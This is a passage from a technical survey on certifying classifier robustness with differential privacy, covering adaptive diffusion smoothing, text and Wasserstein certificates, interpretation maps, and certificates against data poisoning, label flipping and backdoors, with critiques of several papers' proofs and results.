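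During the run, the diffusion model sets how much fresh noise each pixel receives, so the privacy loss of each step is not known in advance. The ordinary composition rule does not cover this case, but a privacy filter does. It tracks the total loss as the run proceeds and blocks any step that would exceed a fixed limit. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) introduced such filters in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*. Smith and Thakurta (2022) proved in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* that a Gaussian DP filter only has to add up the μᵢ² and compare the sum with μ², even when each μᵢ depends on earlier outputs.

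ADDS gives every pixel its own privacy budget. Once the budget runs out, the remaining steps no longer use the real image, so they count as post-processing. The certified L2 radius has the same formula as ordinary Gaussian smoothing with noise σ.

The tests used 250 ImageNet images. The comparison methods were one-shot denoising, which adds noise once and removes it in a single step, and DensePure, which denoises in many steps without guidance and can take a vote over several results. Certified accuracy at radius 0 was:

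| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, 5 votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| ADDS, 5 votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| ADDS, one-shot denoising after the budget runs out | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

ADDS clearly beats one-shot denoising at the two higher noise levels. It leads DensePure by three images at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2.0. These leads are too small to show that guidance helps. Shpilevskiy and colleagues also tuned ADDS at two of the three noise levels.

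The paper's algorithm sets the starting budget for each pixel to 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². The two values are equal at σ = 1. If the experiments used 1/σ, the radii at σ = 2 would be √2 times too large, and ADDS would have received a less noisy image than its competitors.

### What carries over to L1

Both methods rely on Gaussian L2 guarantees, which also hold for L1 changes of the same size. Lyu and colleagues leave certificates designed for other norms to future work, and nobody appears to have published an adaptive certificate designed for L1.

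ARS's masks would not help against L1 attacks, because the change that remains after masking is limited only by the largest weight in the mask. An attacker can put the whole change on one pixel that the mask keeps, and the second step then needs as much noise as before. The same is true of L2 attacks.

Laplace noise also composes less efficiently than Gaussian noise. Under basic composition, the steps' values of ε = L/b add, so two equal steps need a scale of 2b each to match one step with scale b. Two Gaussian steps need only √2 · σ each to match one step with standard deviation σ. For 100 steps, the noise in each step must be 100 times larger with Laplace noise but only 10 times larger with Gaussian noise.

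f-DP accounting recovers part of the loss. Dong and colleagues' composition theorem applies to any trade-off functions, and for two Laplace steps the result can be worked out exactly. At the running example's scores, each step needs a scale of 1.69b instead of 2b. For uniform noise, two steps with allowances δ₁ and δ₂ have a joint allowance of 1 − (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂), slightly less than their sum, so each λ must grow by a factor of 1.76 instead of 2.

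The next table compares L1 radii at scores of 0.9 and 0.05. In the two-step columns each copy of the image has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that their average has the running example's 0.141:

| Noise | One step | Two steps, adding ε or δ | Two steps, f-DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.207 | – | 0.207 |
| Laplace | 0.196 | 0.138 | 0.164 |
| Uniform | 0.208 | 0.147 | 0.167 |

Even with exact accounting, the second step reduces the certified radius by 16% for Laplace noise and 20% for uniform noise. For confident predictions, Laplace noise can also lose its advantage over Gaussian noise. With two labels and a top score of 0.99, the certified radius is 0.391 for one Laplace step and 0.329 for Gaussian noise, but only 0.301 for two Laplace steps. Gaussian noise is therefore a strong starting point for an adaptive L1 defence, although it is seldom the best choice for a single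 step.

f-DP helps Laplace noise more when there are many steps. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for privacy, which shows that a long sequence of steps, each with a small ε, behaves like Gaussian DP with μ² equal to the sum of the ε². The required noise scale therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps. For 100 steps in the running example, it is about 13b instead of 100b.

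These savings assume that the designer fixes every noise scale in advance. If the scales depend on earlier outputs, the obvious f-DP filter can fail. This filter composes the trade-off functions of the steps actually taken and stops at a limit. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to trade-off functions that cross. For example, one second step may help an observer who allows few false alarms, while another may help an observer who allows many. Choosing between them after seeing the first output can reveal more than fixing either choice in advance, but the filter checks only the steps taken.

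Regehr, Hu and colleagues prove in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) that this can happen even when every step satisfies pure DP. Adding up the ε values remains valid but requires the larger noise scales. They also give a better filter, based on Gaussian DP. In the average case, as the number of steps grows, it permits as many pure-DP steps as if their ε values had been fixed in advance. An L1 defence that takes many small Laplace steps could use this filter to choose its noise scales during the run.

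## Where has the method been used beyond image classification?

PixelDP's robustness condition holds for any randomized computation that satisfies DP with respect to the distance between two inputs, whether or not those inputs are images. Researchers have therefore applied the argument to text, to changes that move brightness within an image, and to explanations of predictions.

### What a new domain has to supply

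A new application needs a way to measure distance between inputs, randomness that provides differential privacy with respect to that distance, and an output with known bounds. The distance should be small for changes an attacker could make unnoticed.

The distance can be adapted to tabular data, such as the records that banks and hospitals use. Changes in age and income have different units and can't be added directly, but each column can have Laplace noise with its own scale, bᵢ. A change of αᵢ in column i then contributes |αᵢ|/bᵢ to ε. With average scores of 0.9 and 0.05, PixelDP's proof covers every change for which these contributions add up to less than ½ · ln 18, or 1.445. If the scales are 2 years for age and $3,000 for income, a one-year change in age contributes 0.5, so the proof still holds if income also changes by up to about $2,800.

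The applications differ in what they treat as a record and what they keep stable:

| Task | Record | Randomness | What stays stable | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a number | One input value | Laplace or Gaussian noise | The average prediction, within an interval | DP |
| Classifying text | One word | Randomly chosen synonyms | The label | DP |
| Classifying images with moved brightness | One flow between neighbouring pixels | Laplace noise | The label | DP |
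| Explaining a prediction | One pixel value | Laplace, Gaussian or flatter noise | Most of the pixels ranked as important | Rényi DP |
| Labelling every pixel or graph node | One input value | Noise that varies across the input | A minimum number of labels | Averaging over noise, without DP |

### Predicting a number

A regression model returns a number, such as a temperature, which can be negative. Lemma 1 does not cover negative outputs, and an earlier version of the PixelDP paper made an incorrect claim about them. The error did not affect classification, where scores are never negative.

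Lecuyer and colleagues corrected the claim in an appendix. They split the output into a positive part A₊ and a negative part A₋, so that A = A₊ − A₋ and neither part is ever below zero. Lemma 1 then applies to each part. The average is highest if the positive part grows by the full factor e^ε while the negative part shrinks by the same factor, and lowest if the reverse happens. Under pure DP the limits are

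e^(−ε) · E[A₊(x)] − e^ε · E[A₋(x)] ≤ E[A(x′)] ≤ e^ε · E[A₊(x)] − e^(−ε) · E[A₋(x)].

For example, if a noisy output is 1 or −1 with equal probability and ε is 0.5, the average is 0 and the limits are −0.521 and 0.521. With a positive δ, each limit moves outwards by at most δ times the width of the output range. For outputs between −1,000 and 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this shift could be as large as 100, so Lecuyer and colleagues recommend a comparatively small δ when the range is large. Unbounded outputs need pure DP, for example from Laplace noise.

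The width of the interval is (e^ε − e^(−ε)) times the average absolute output, so it depends on where the output scale has its zero. Suppose half of a network's noisy runs predict 19°C and half predict 21°C, and ε is 0.1. Applied directly, the lemma bounds the average between 18.1°C and 22.1°C. If the designer first subtracts 20 from every prediction, the outputs become −1 and 1, and the interval shrinks to between 19.9°C and 20.1°C.

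To compute a certificate, the program estimates the averages of A₊ and A₋ separately. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest bounding the error of these estimates with Hoeffding's inequality or a related bound that also uses the measured variance. Both require bounded outputs, so in practice the program has to clip extreme predictions even with Laplace noise. The paper reports no regression experiment.

### Why L1 is a poor distance between texts

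A text classifier usually turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. A designer could add Laplace noise to these numbers and certify an L1 radius. The proof would hold, but it would be hard to tell from the radius which texts it covers. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights of the next layer leaves the model's output unchanged but doubles every L1 distance. Inserting one word near the start of a text moves every later word by one place, which changes almost all the numbers representing the text. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Text-CRS* that words have no natural numerical relationship, so L1 and L2 norms cannot directly measure the distance between texts.

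Embeddings are also more crowded in some regions than in others. *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations* (2020) explains that strong Laplace noise tends to replace words with dissimilar ones more often in crowded regions than in sparse ones. The paper proposes a mechanism that adapts to the local density, and uses the mechanism to produce altered texts for training.

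### The exponential mechanism for words

In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) count words instead of using embeddings. Their method, WordDP, treats a text as the database and each word as a record. The attacker may replace up to L words with synonyms from a fixed table.

WordDP gets its randomness from the exponential mechanism, which picks one item at random from a list of candidates. Each candidate r has a utility u(r), and the mechanism chooses it with probability proportional to

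exp(ε · u(r) / (2Δu)),

where Δu is the most that any candidate's utility can change between neighbouring inputs. Such a change alters each candidate's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of all the weights also changes by at most e^(ε/2), so each probability changes by at most e^ε, as pure DP requires.

In WordDP, the candidates are all the versions of the input text with at most L words replaced. A candidate has a high utility if the classifier gives it nearly the same scores as the input text. WordDP averages the scores of the chosen candidates and certifies the label if pA > e^(2ε) · pB, which is PixelDP's condition with δ = 0. With the paper's range of utilities, at ε = 1 the candidate with the highest utility is only 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the one with the lowest.

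Calculating the exact probabilities would require running the classifier on every candidate. Wang and colleagues instead draw n candidates with equal probability and weight their scores afterwards, which takes n + 1 runs.

The privacy proof has a gap, because the list of candidates depends on the input. For a ten-word text in which each word has one synonym, with L = 1, the candidates are the text itself and ten versions with one word replaced. If the classifier labels these 11 texts A and all others B, WordDP certifies label A against one replacement at any ε. But if an attacker replaces one word, the new candidates are the altered text, the original and nine texts with two replacements. The classifier labels those nine B, and at ε = 1 they carry 69% of the weight, so WordDP's label changes to B.

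The gap closes if L is at least the number of replaceable words and, as the paper assumes, all the words in a group of synonyms share the same list, because both texts then have the same candidates. But under that assumption, a simpler method gives a perfect guarantee. If the classifier replaces every word with a member of its group chosen uniformly at random, swapping synonyms doesn't change the distribution of texts it classifies.

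Wang and colleagues also make a smaller error in the sensitivity. They assume that the L1 distance between two lists of scores is at most 1, but it can reach 2. Correcting this raises ε by up to 37%.

### WordDP's results

Wang and colleagues tested WordDP with a single-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. They used two datasets, IMDB (film reviews labelled positive or negative) and AG News (news articles in four categories). Certified accuracy on IMDB fell to almost zero when ε reached about 1.5. At that value, certification requires the top label's average score to be about 20 times the runner-up's, which means a score of about 95.3% when there are two labels.

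The paper's main results are for texts altered by PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. On these texts, the undefended network was 17.2% accurate on IMDB and 19.4% on AG News. WordDP's best results were 97.2% and 71.9%, but these are its accuracies on only the attacked texts whose originals had a certificate, not certified accuracies. Two defences without certificates reached 82.3% and 90.9% on AG News, measured on all attacked texts.

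The 71.9% figure suggests that some of the certificates may have been false. If they all held, no attack they covered could change a certified label, and the figure would match accuracy on the same texts before the attack. Wang and colleagues describe WordDP's accuracy on unaltered texts as close to 100%, and they tested only attacks with at most L replacements. The gap could also be due to PWWS using replacements the certificates did not cover, since it takes its synonyms from the WordNet database and the certificates' synonym lists may come from embeddings.

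WordDP took 6.3 seconds per IMDB review and 3.2 seconds per AG News article. SAFER, a certified method from 2020, took 230 and 97 seconds.

### Text certificates without differential privacy

SAFER also averages predictions over random synonyms, but its certificate depends on how much the synonym lists of two words overlap. For example, if a word and its replacement each have ten substitutes and share eight of them, swapping the words changes any average score by at most 0.2. The reasoning is the same as for uniform noise, except that the overlap is between word lists instead of cubes.

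Text-CRS extends smoothing to four ways of altering a text, each with its own randomness:

| Change to the text | Randomness | Norm in the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | Staircase-shaped noise, which favours close synonyms | L1 |
| Reordering words | Uniform | L1 |
| Inserting words | Gaussian noise on the embeddings | L2 |
| Deleting words | Each word is randomly kept or set to zero | Number of words |

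Zhang and colleagues describe each attack as a rearrangement of the words combined with a change to their embeddings. They prove a separate smoothing theorem for each type of attack, rather than deriving the L1 radii from PixelDP's argument. They tested the method on three datasets of news articles and reviews, with an LSTM and with BERT, a much larger pre-trained language model. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across several attacks and models, so this figure doesn't show how the method compares with WordDP on any one of them.

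### Certifying against moved brightness

Shifting an image sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but the L1 distance between the two versions can be very large. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, suits such changes better. It is the least work needed to turn one image into the other by moving brightness between pixels, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Both images must have the same total brightness, which is usually scaled to 1.

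For example, a row of three pixels might have brightness 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Moving 0.2 of brightness from the first pixel to the second has a Wasserstein size of 0.2. Moving it to the third has a size of 0.4, because it travels twice as far. The L1 size is 0.4 in both cases.

In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi (2019) turned an L1 certificate into one for the Wasserstein distance. They describe a change to an image as a list of flows, one for each pair of neighbouring pixels. Each flow is the amount of brightness that passes from one pixel to the other. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and 1,512 such pairs. Many lists of flows can produce the same change, and the smallest L1 size among them equals the Wasserstein distance when the distance between pixels is also measured in L1.

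The method adds independent Laplace noise to the flows. An attack of Wasserstein size r corresponds to some list of flows with L1 size r. Because flows add up, attacking the image before adding the noise is the same as shifting all the noisy flows by that list. The noise therefore satisfies pure DP with ε = r/b, and PixelDP's formula gives a Wasserstein radius of

r = (b/2) · ln(pA/pB).

In the published condition, σ is the noise's standard deviation, and the condition includes the factor of √2 that PixelDP's notation leaves unclear. The published radii are smaller by another factor of √2 because the attacks in the tests used the straight-line distance between pixels.

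### Why noise on flows costs less accuracy

Each flow moves brightness from one pixel to its neighbour. Flows inside a patch of the image don't change the patch's total brightness, so only flows across its edge affect the total. For a square patch k pixels wide, the variance of the total is 4kσ² with noise on flows, compared with k²σ² with noise on pixels. Noise on flows therefore gives a fifth of the variance for a patch 20 pixels wide, but more variance than noise on pixels for patches narrower than four pixels, so the method suits images in which large shapes matter most.

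On MNIST at σ = 0.01, the network correctly classified 95.0% of single noisy images with noise on flows and 89.3% with noise on pixels. The median certified radius with noise on flows was 0.0132, compared with 0.0053 for a radius converted from an ordinary L1 certificate. The best radius for pixel noise at any noise level was 0.0062.

A radius of 0.0132 covers a change that moves 1.3% of a digit's brightness by one pixel. Moving the whole digit by one pixel has a Wasserstein size of 1, about 76 times as large. On CIFAR-10, the best median radius was only 0.000223, with an accuracy of 77.6%.

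Part of this weakness comes from PixelDP's loose bound, which Levine and Feizi used because the tight Laplace proof was not yet available. They treated all the other labels as one, so a radius of 0.0132 corresponds to a top label with about 99.5% of the votes. For the same votes, the tight formula gives 0.023. Even 0.023 is far below the attack sizes the network withstood in tests, which had a median of about a hundred times the certified radius.

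*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies the method to time series with one measurement at each step, as a defence against the attack it proposes. The mathematics is simpler for a sequence because only one list of flows turns one sequence into another. Each flow is the difference between the two sequences' running totals at that point.

### Keeping an explanation stable

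An interpretation map gives each pixel a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. Attackers can change the map without changing the predicted label. A doctor who uses the map to find the suspicious part of a skin photograph might then examine the wrong area.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies how many of the k most important pixels remain in the top k after an attack. The method makes an importance map for each of many noisy copies of the image. In each map, it replaces every pixel's raw score with a set number of points based on the pixel's rank, then averages the points across the maps. The points add up to 1, which bounds the output, as a DP argument requires.

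The proof relies on the Rényi DP guarantee that the noise gives the ranking. This guarantee limits the divergence between the average maps before and after an attack. Replacing a given number of top pixels requires a minimum divergence, so an attack that causes less cannot replace that many.

For Laplace noise and L1 attacks, PixelDP's formula gives a simpler version, with pixels in place of labels. One pixel's average stays above another's for every L1 change smaller than b/2 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two averages. Suppose k is 100 and the goal is to keep at least 90 of the top 100 pixels. To defeat this, an attacker must replace at least 11 of them, which requires lifting a pixel ranked 111th or lower above one ranked 90th or higher. If the 90th pixel's average is twice the 111th's and b is 0.1, the certified L1 radius is 0.05 · ln 2, or about 0.035.

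Liu and colleagues tested only L∞ attacks, on photographs of everyday objects from the VOC2007 collection, with VGG-16, a large image network. They report these overlaps:

| L∞ attack size | Guaranteed overlap | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| 0.03 | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| 0.04 | 27.1% | 62.8% |

The proof does not support the guaranteed figures because it calculates the divergence for noise on a single value and applies the result to the whole image. An L∞ attack can shift every value at once, and the divergences of independent values add up, so the total divergence grows with the size of the image. The L1 case with Laplace noise avoids this problem.

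The measured figures may also be too favourable, because Liu and colleagues designed the attacks against an undefended interpretation method and then applied the altered images to their own method. In this test, their maps kept about 10% more of the top pixels than an earlier smoothing method. The lead was larger when only a few noisy copies were available, and with 15 copies the overlap was 60.8%, compared with 47.7% for the earlier method.

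### Many predictions from one input

Some models make many predictions at once. Image segmentation labels every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian, and node classification labels every member of a network, such as each paper in a citation network. A certifier can compute a radius for each prediction and count how many radii exceed the attack size. SegCertify, a 2021 segmentation method, does this with Gaussian noise. But counting this way allows the attacker a different change to the input for each prediction, when a real attacker must use one altered input against all of them.

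Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) use this restriction in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*. They divide an image into a grid and smooth the predictions for each cell separately, with little noise near the cell and more far away. Each prediction then tolerates larger changes in distant parts of the image, so an attacker has to divide the budget between regions.

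Suppose two predictions use Laplace noise and have the running example's scores. The first uses b = 0.1 on the left half of the image and b = 0.4 on the right half, and the second does the reverse. Changing the left half by 0.145 exceeds the first prediction's guarantee, and changing the right half by the same amount exceeds the second's. Checking each prediction separately therefore certifies neither at an L1 budget of 0.2. But one altered image must differ by at least 0.231 in total to exceed both guarantees, so at least one of the two predictions stays the same within that budget.

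Schuchardt and colleagues use existing smoothing certificates, such as those for Gaussian and uniform noise, instead of PixelDP's DP argument. They find how the attacker can best divide the budget by solving an integer program, an optimization in which some quantities must be whole numbers. A faster approximation also gives a valid certificate, though it may guarantee fewer predictions. They report both higher accuracy and stronger certificates on segmentation and node classification.

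The collective certificate's gain over certifying predictions separately depends on each prediction relying mainly on its own part of the input. If all predictions use the same noise everywhere, each has an ordinary radius, and a single change to the input can exceed several of those radii at once. The collective certificate then guarantees no more predictions than certifying each one separately.

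## Can the same argument protect against tampered or exposed data?

PixelDP applies DP to the pixels of a single test image. Private training uses the same definition but treats the training set as the database and each training example as a record. This limits how much anyone can learn about one example from the finished model.

Privacy for training data and certified robustness to input changes do not imply each other. A model with weights chosen before data collection reveals nothing about the training examples, so it has ε = 0, but changing one pixel may still change its predicted label. A PixelDP network may have memorized its training photographs and still give certified predictions.

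### How private training works

The usual method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network in many small steps. Each step of DP-SGD has four parts:

1. Choose a random batch by including each training example with a small probability γ.
2. Calculate a gradient for each chosen example, which shows how to adjust the weights to reduce the error on that example.
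3. Shrink every gradient whose L2 length exceeds a limit C until its length is C.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and use the result to update the weights.

The limit C ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. PixelDP normalizes the weights of the layers before the noise layer for the same purpose. By post-processing, the guarantee also covers anything computed from the trained weights, including predictions.

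### From private training to poisoning certificates

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training set to make the model misbehave later. Lemma 1, which limits how far an average score can move, also applies here. The random computation is now the whole process of training a model and scoring one fixed test input, and the average is over training runs. If training satisfies pure DP with parameter ε for one changed record, it satisfies pure DP with Rε for R changed records. PixelDP's condition then certifies the prediction as long as

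R < ln(pA/pB) / (2ε).

If the top two classes have average scores of 0.9 and 0.05, the prediction is guaranteed to withstand changes to any 14 records at ε = 0.1, but only one at ε = 1. Using the complement inequality raises the guarantee at ε = 0.1 to 18 records.

Each noisy run now requires training a new model, so estimating the averages takes a lot of computation. A single privately trained model protects its training records but has no poisoning certificate, because one run provides very little information about the average. As with PixelDP's repeated runs, publishing 1,000 such models would use far more of the privacy budget than publishing one but would not weaken the certificate.

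*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) applies this connection to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In such a certificate, R is the number of malicious participants if a record is everything one participant contributes, or the number of altered examples if a record is a single example.

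The paper uses (ε, δ)-DP, which gives weaker certificates than f-DP. Suppose training satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = 0.1 for one record. At scores of 0.9 and 0.05, f-DP certifies 14 changed records. Setting δ to 0.00001, a typical choice for privacy, gives ε = 0.34, and PixelDP's condition then certifies only 4. The best single pair of ε and δ certifies 10.

### Flipped labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) addresses an attacker who changes only the training labels, for example by marking spam as legitimate email. The classifier is the majority vote of models trained on labels that are each flipped with probability q.

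They avoid training these models one by one. An existing network turns each image into a list of features, and only a linear least-squares layer learns from the labels. The prediction for a test image is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with a threshold at one half. Since the flips are independent, the Chernoff inequality, which limits how often such a sum strays far from its average, gives a lower bound p on the winning label's share. The method needs no sampling, so the certificate has no failure probability. With two labels, it covers up to

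r = −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q))

changed labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues derived this formula from the KL divergence (the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio), not from DP. Random flipping also satisfies pure DP, with ε = ln((1 − q)/q) for each label. The complement inequality then certifies −ln(2(1 − p))/ε changed labels, which is almost twice as many as the formula when q is small and the prediction is very confident. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe a tight calculation that certifies about twice as many as their formula, so the DP argument recovers most of that gain at low noise.

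One test of the method used Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of the test images, changing at most 23 labels was enough to alter an undefended model's prediction. With q = 0.0001, the certified classifier was provably correct on 81.3% of the test images against up to 23 changes. At this noise level, about 84% of the random training sets contain no flipped labels. The formula certifies 23 changes only if the losing label's share is below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴. No practical amount of sampling could establish a share that small, and the calculation required high-precision arithmetic.

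On CIFAR-10, the method with q = 0.12 kept a certified accuracy of 50% against up to 175 changed labels out of 50,000. On an easier task, telling handwritten ones from sevens, the defense lowered ordinary accuracy moderately, from 99.1% to 94.5%. The certificate is valid only if the attacker has not influenced the features, so Rosenfeld and colleagues learned them without labels or from other classes of image.

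### Backdoors

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input. The attacker trains the model to behave normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. A certificate therefore has to cover R changes to the training set and a change to the test input at the same time.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats random training and noisy prediction as two steps of one DP computation. In principle, f-DP describes how their guarantees combine, but the result is hard to calculate when the steps are so different. The paper uses the privacy profile instead, a function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. Existing privacy software can combine such profiles numerically. The prediction is safe if

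max e^(−ε)(pA − δ(ε)) + max e^(−ε)(1 − pB − δ(ε)) > 1,

where each maximum is over all values of ε. The first term is the lowest possible average for the top label, and the second is one minus the highest possible average for a rival. As in f-DP accounting, each label gets its own best ε. Here ε may also be negative, which brings in the complement inequality.

One of the training methods in the paper is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). It splits the training set into N separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote. Drawing one of the N models at random makes this a DP computation. After R changes to the training data, the draw hits an affected model with probability at most R/N, and in every other case the noise at prediction time protects the input as usual. If that noise has the profile δ₁(ε), the two steps together have

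δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ₁(ε).

The paper tests this with Gaussian noise and L2 changes to the test image, but the formula also holds for Laplace noise and L1 changes. The table shows the calculated L1 radii for N = 100 and the running example (b = 0.1, pA = 0.9, pB = 0.05, sensitivity 1):

| Changes to the training data | Certified L1 radius for the test image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.196 |
| 10 | 0.169 |
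| 20 | 0.139 |
| 30 | 0.098 |
| 40 | 0.029 |
| 43 or more | none |

For DP-SGD, the paper fine-tunes a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with σ = 3 and batches of about 128 images. It reports that each step behaves much like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/γ. By that approximation, eight passes through CIFAR-10 satisfy Gaussian DP with μ of about 0.048 per image. Scores of 0.9 and 0.05 would then certify a prediction against about 30 added or removed images out of 50,000. With the same scores, DPA with 100 parts would certify it against 42 changes. The two methods are unlikely to produce equal scores in practice, because each DPA model learns from only 500 images, while DP-SGD uses all of them but adds noise.

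The paper reports higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD than an earlier analysis based on Rényi divergence, and corrects an error in that analysis. Changing R examples can move the summed gradient R times as far as changing one example, but the earlier proof assumed the same limit for both. The correction divides the effective noise by R.

The paper's certificates for a different attack may be too large. In this attack, the attacker changes up to R training images, each by a limited L2 distance. The defence adds Gaussian noise to the images, and the proof limits the chance that the noise fails to hide the changes. But the proof appears to use the L2 distance for only one image, when changing R images by s each gives a combined distance of s√R.

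Certification with DP-SGD takes a lot of computation because it requires training many models. The software must also check R + 1 cases for each R, one for every split between added and removed examples. The paper points out that this work happens before deployment and can run across many machines.

### Privacy and robustness in one model

Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, tried to protect the training records and certify test inputs with the same noise. During training, their method, StoBatch, adds Laplace noise to the training images, to the outputs of the first hidden layer, and to the part of the loss function that uses the labels. The batches are fixed and do not overlap, and StoBatch draws the noise only once, so the privacy budget does not grow with the number of training steps. The total is

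ε₁ + ε₁/γₓ + ε₁/γ + ε₂.

Here ε₁ covers training the first layer and ε₂ the labels. The terms with γₓ and γ, which are ratios set by the batch size and the noise, cover the noisy images and the noisy hidden layer.

This sum appears to understate the privacy loss because two kinds of neighbour are confused in it. The terms for the images and the hidden layer allow for an L1 change of 1, as PixelDP does for a test image, but neighbouring training sets differ by a whole image. Replacing a handwritten digit with 784 values between −1 and 1 can produce an L1 change of up to 1,568. The published algorithm also adds the same noise values to every image, so subtracting one noisy image from another cancels the noise.

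At prediction time, StoBatch multiplies the scores from two noisy versions of the network, one with noise on the input and one with noise on the hidden layer. If the two placements tolerate changes of size κ and φ at a given ε, the product tolerates κφ/(κ + φ), which is smaller than either. Multiplying also widens the ratio between the top two labels' scores, which offsets the loss. With exact averages and the same runner-up in both versions, the combined radius always lies between the two separate ones, so the better placement alone would certify at least as much as the combination, which Phan and colleagues present as an advantage.

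DP-CERT, from *Augment then Smooth* (2023), provides the privacy and robustness guarantees separately. It trains with DP-SGD on several altered copies of each example and averages their gradients before clipping the average to the limit C, so each example still contributes at most C. The copies are made with Gaussian noise in one version and adversarial changes in another. The noisy copies serve the same purpose as the noise in PixelDP's training. The trained model classifies by ordinary randomized smoothing, which adds nothing to the privacy budget because it is post-processing of the trained weights. The extra copies take more computation, and the certificate covers changes to test inputs but not poisoned training data.

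### Using a certificate to hide the input

A certificate can also protect the privacy of the person who submits the input, because a label reveals less about an input if many nearby inputs would receive the same label. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an input x as having (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, every input within distance R of x gets the same label as x. In the running example, an observer who sees only the label cannot tell the image from any other within an L1 distance of 0.145.

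The proof considers an observer who tries to tell whether the input was x or a particular neighbour x′. If both inputs have the same label, the observer can only guess and is right half the time. The labels differ with probability at most α, and even if the observer is always right in that case, the overall success rate is at most 1/2 + α/2. With α = 0.01, that is 50.5%.

This calculation assumes that the service returns the true majority label, not an estimate. If x′ lies near the edge of the certified region, its top two labels may be almost tied, and a real service may return the wrong label nearly half the time. The observer could then guess correctly about 75% of the time. A service that declines to answer in such cases also gives the observer a clue.

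Robust Privacy covers only inputs that have a certificate, each within its own radius, whereas DP covers every pair of neighbours. Two almost identical inputs near a boundary between labels can receive different labels, so an exact majority-vote classifier cannot satisfy pure DP in the input unless it always returns the same label. DP-SGD protects training records but does not hide what a user submits.

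Jin and colleagues first tested whether an attacker who knew everything else in a patient's record could work out the patient's age from a "high-risk" label. Without protection, the label left a median range of 23.5 years for the patient's age. Smoothing with 5,000 runs per query widened the range to 27.7 years when accuracy fell by about seven percentage points, and to 30.0 years when accuracy fell by about 16 points.

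They also tested model inversion, in which an attacker repeatedly queries a face classifier and adjusts an artificial image until it resembles a person in the training data. The results for some of the settings were:

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Random changes to the released label | 95.4% | 71% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
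| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |

These figures compare the practical effects of the defences, not their guarantees. The DP-SGD models had ε between 3 million and 115 million, too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. The smoothed classifier returned a label for every query without checking for a certificate. Jin and colleagues used the attack's recommended settings, so the test does not show how well an attack designed for smoothed classifiers would do.

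Smoothing offers little protection against an attacker who wants to copy the whole model. In a test on CIFAR-10, the copy became less accurate mainly when the original did. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries to counter this attack. They expect a service could train its model with DP-SGD and answer queries with Robust Privacy, but leave the combination to future work.
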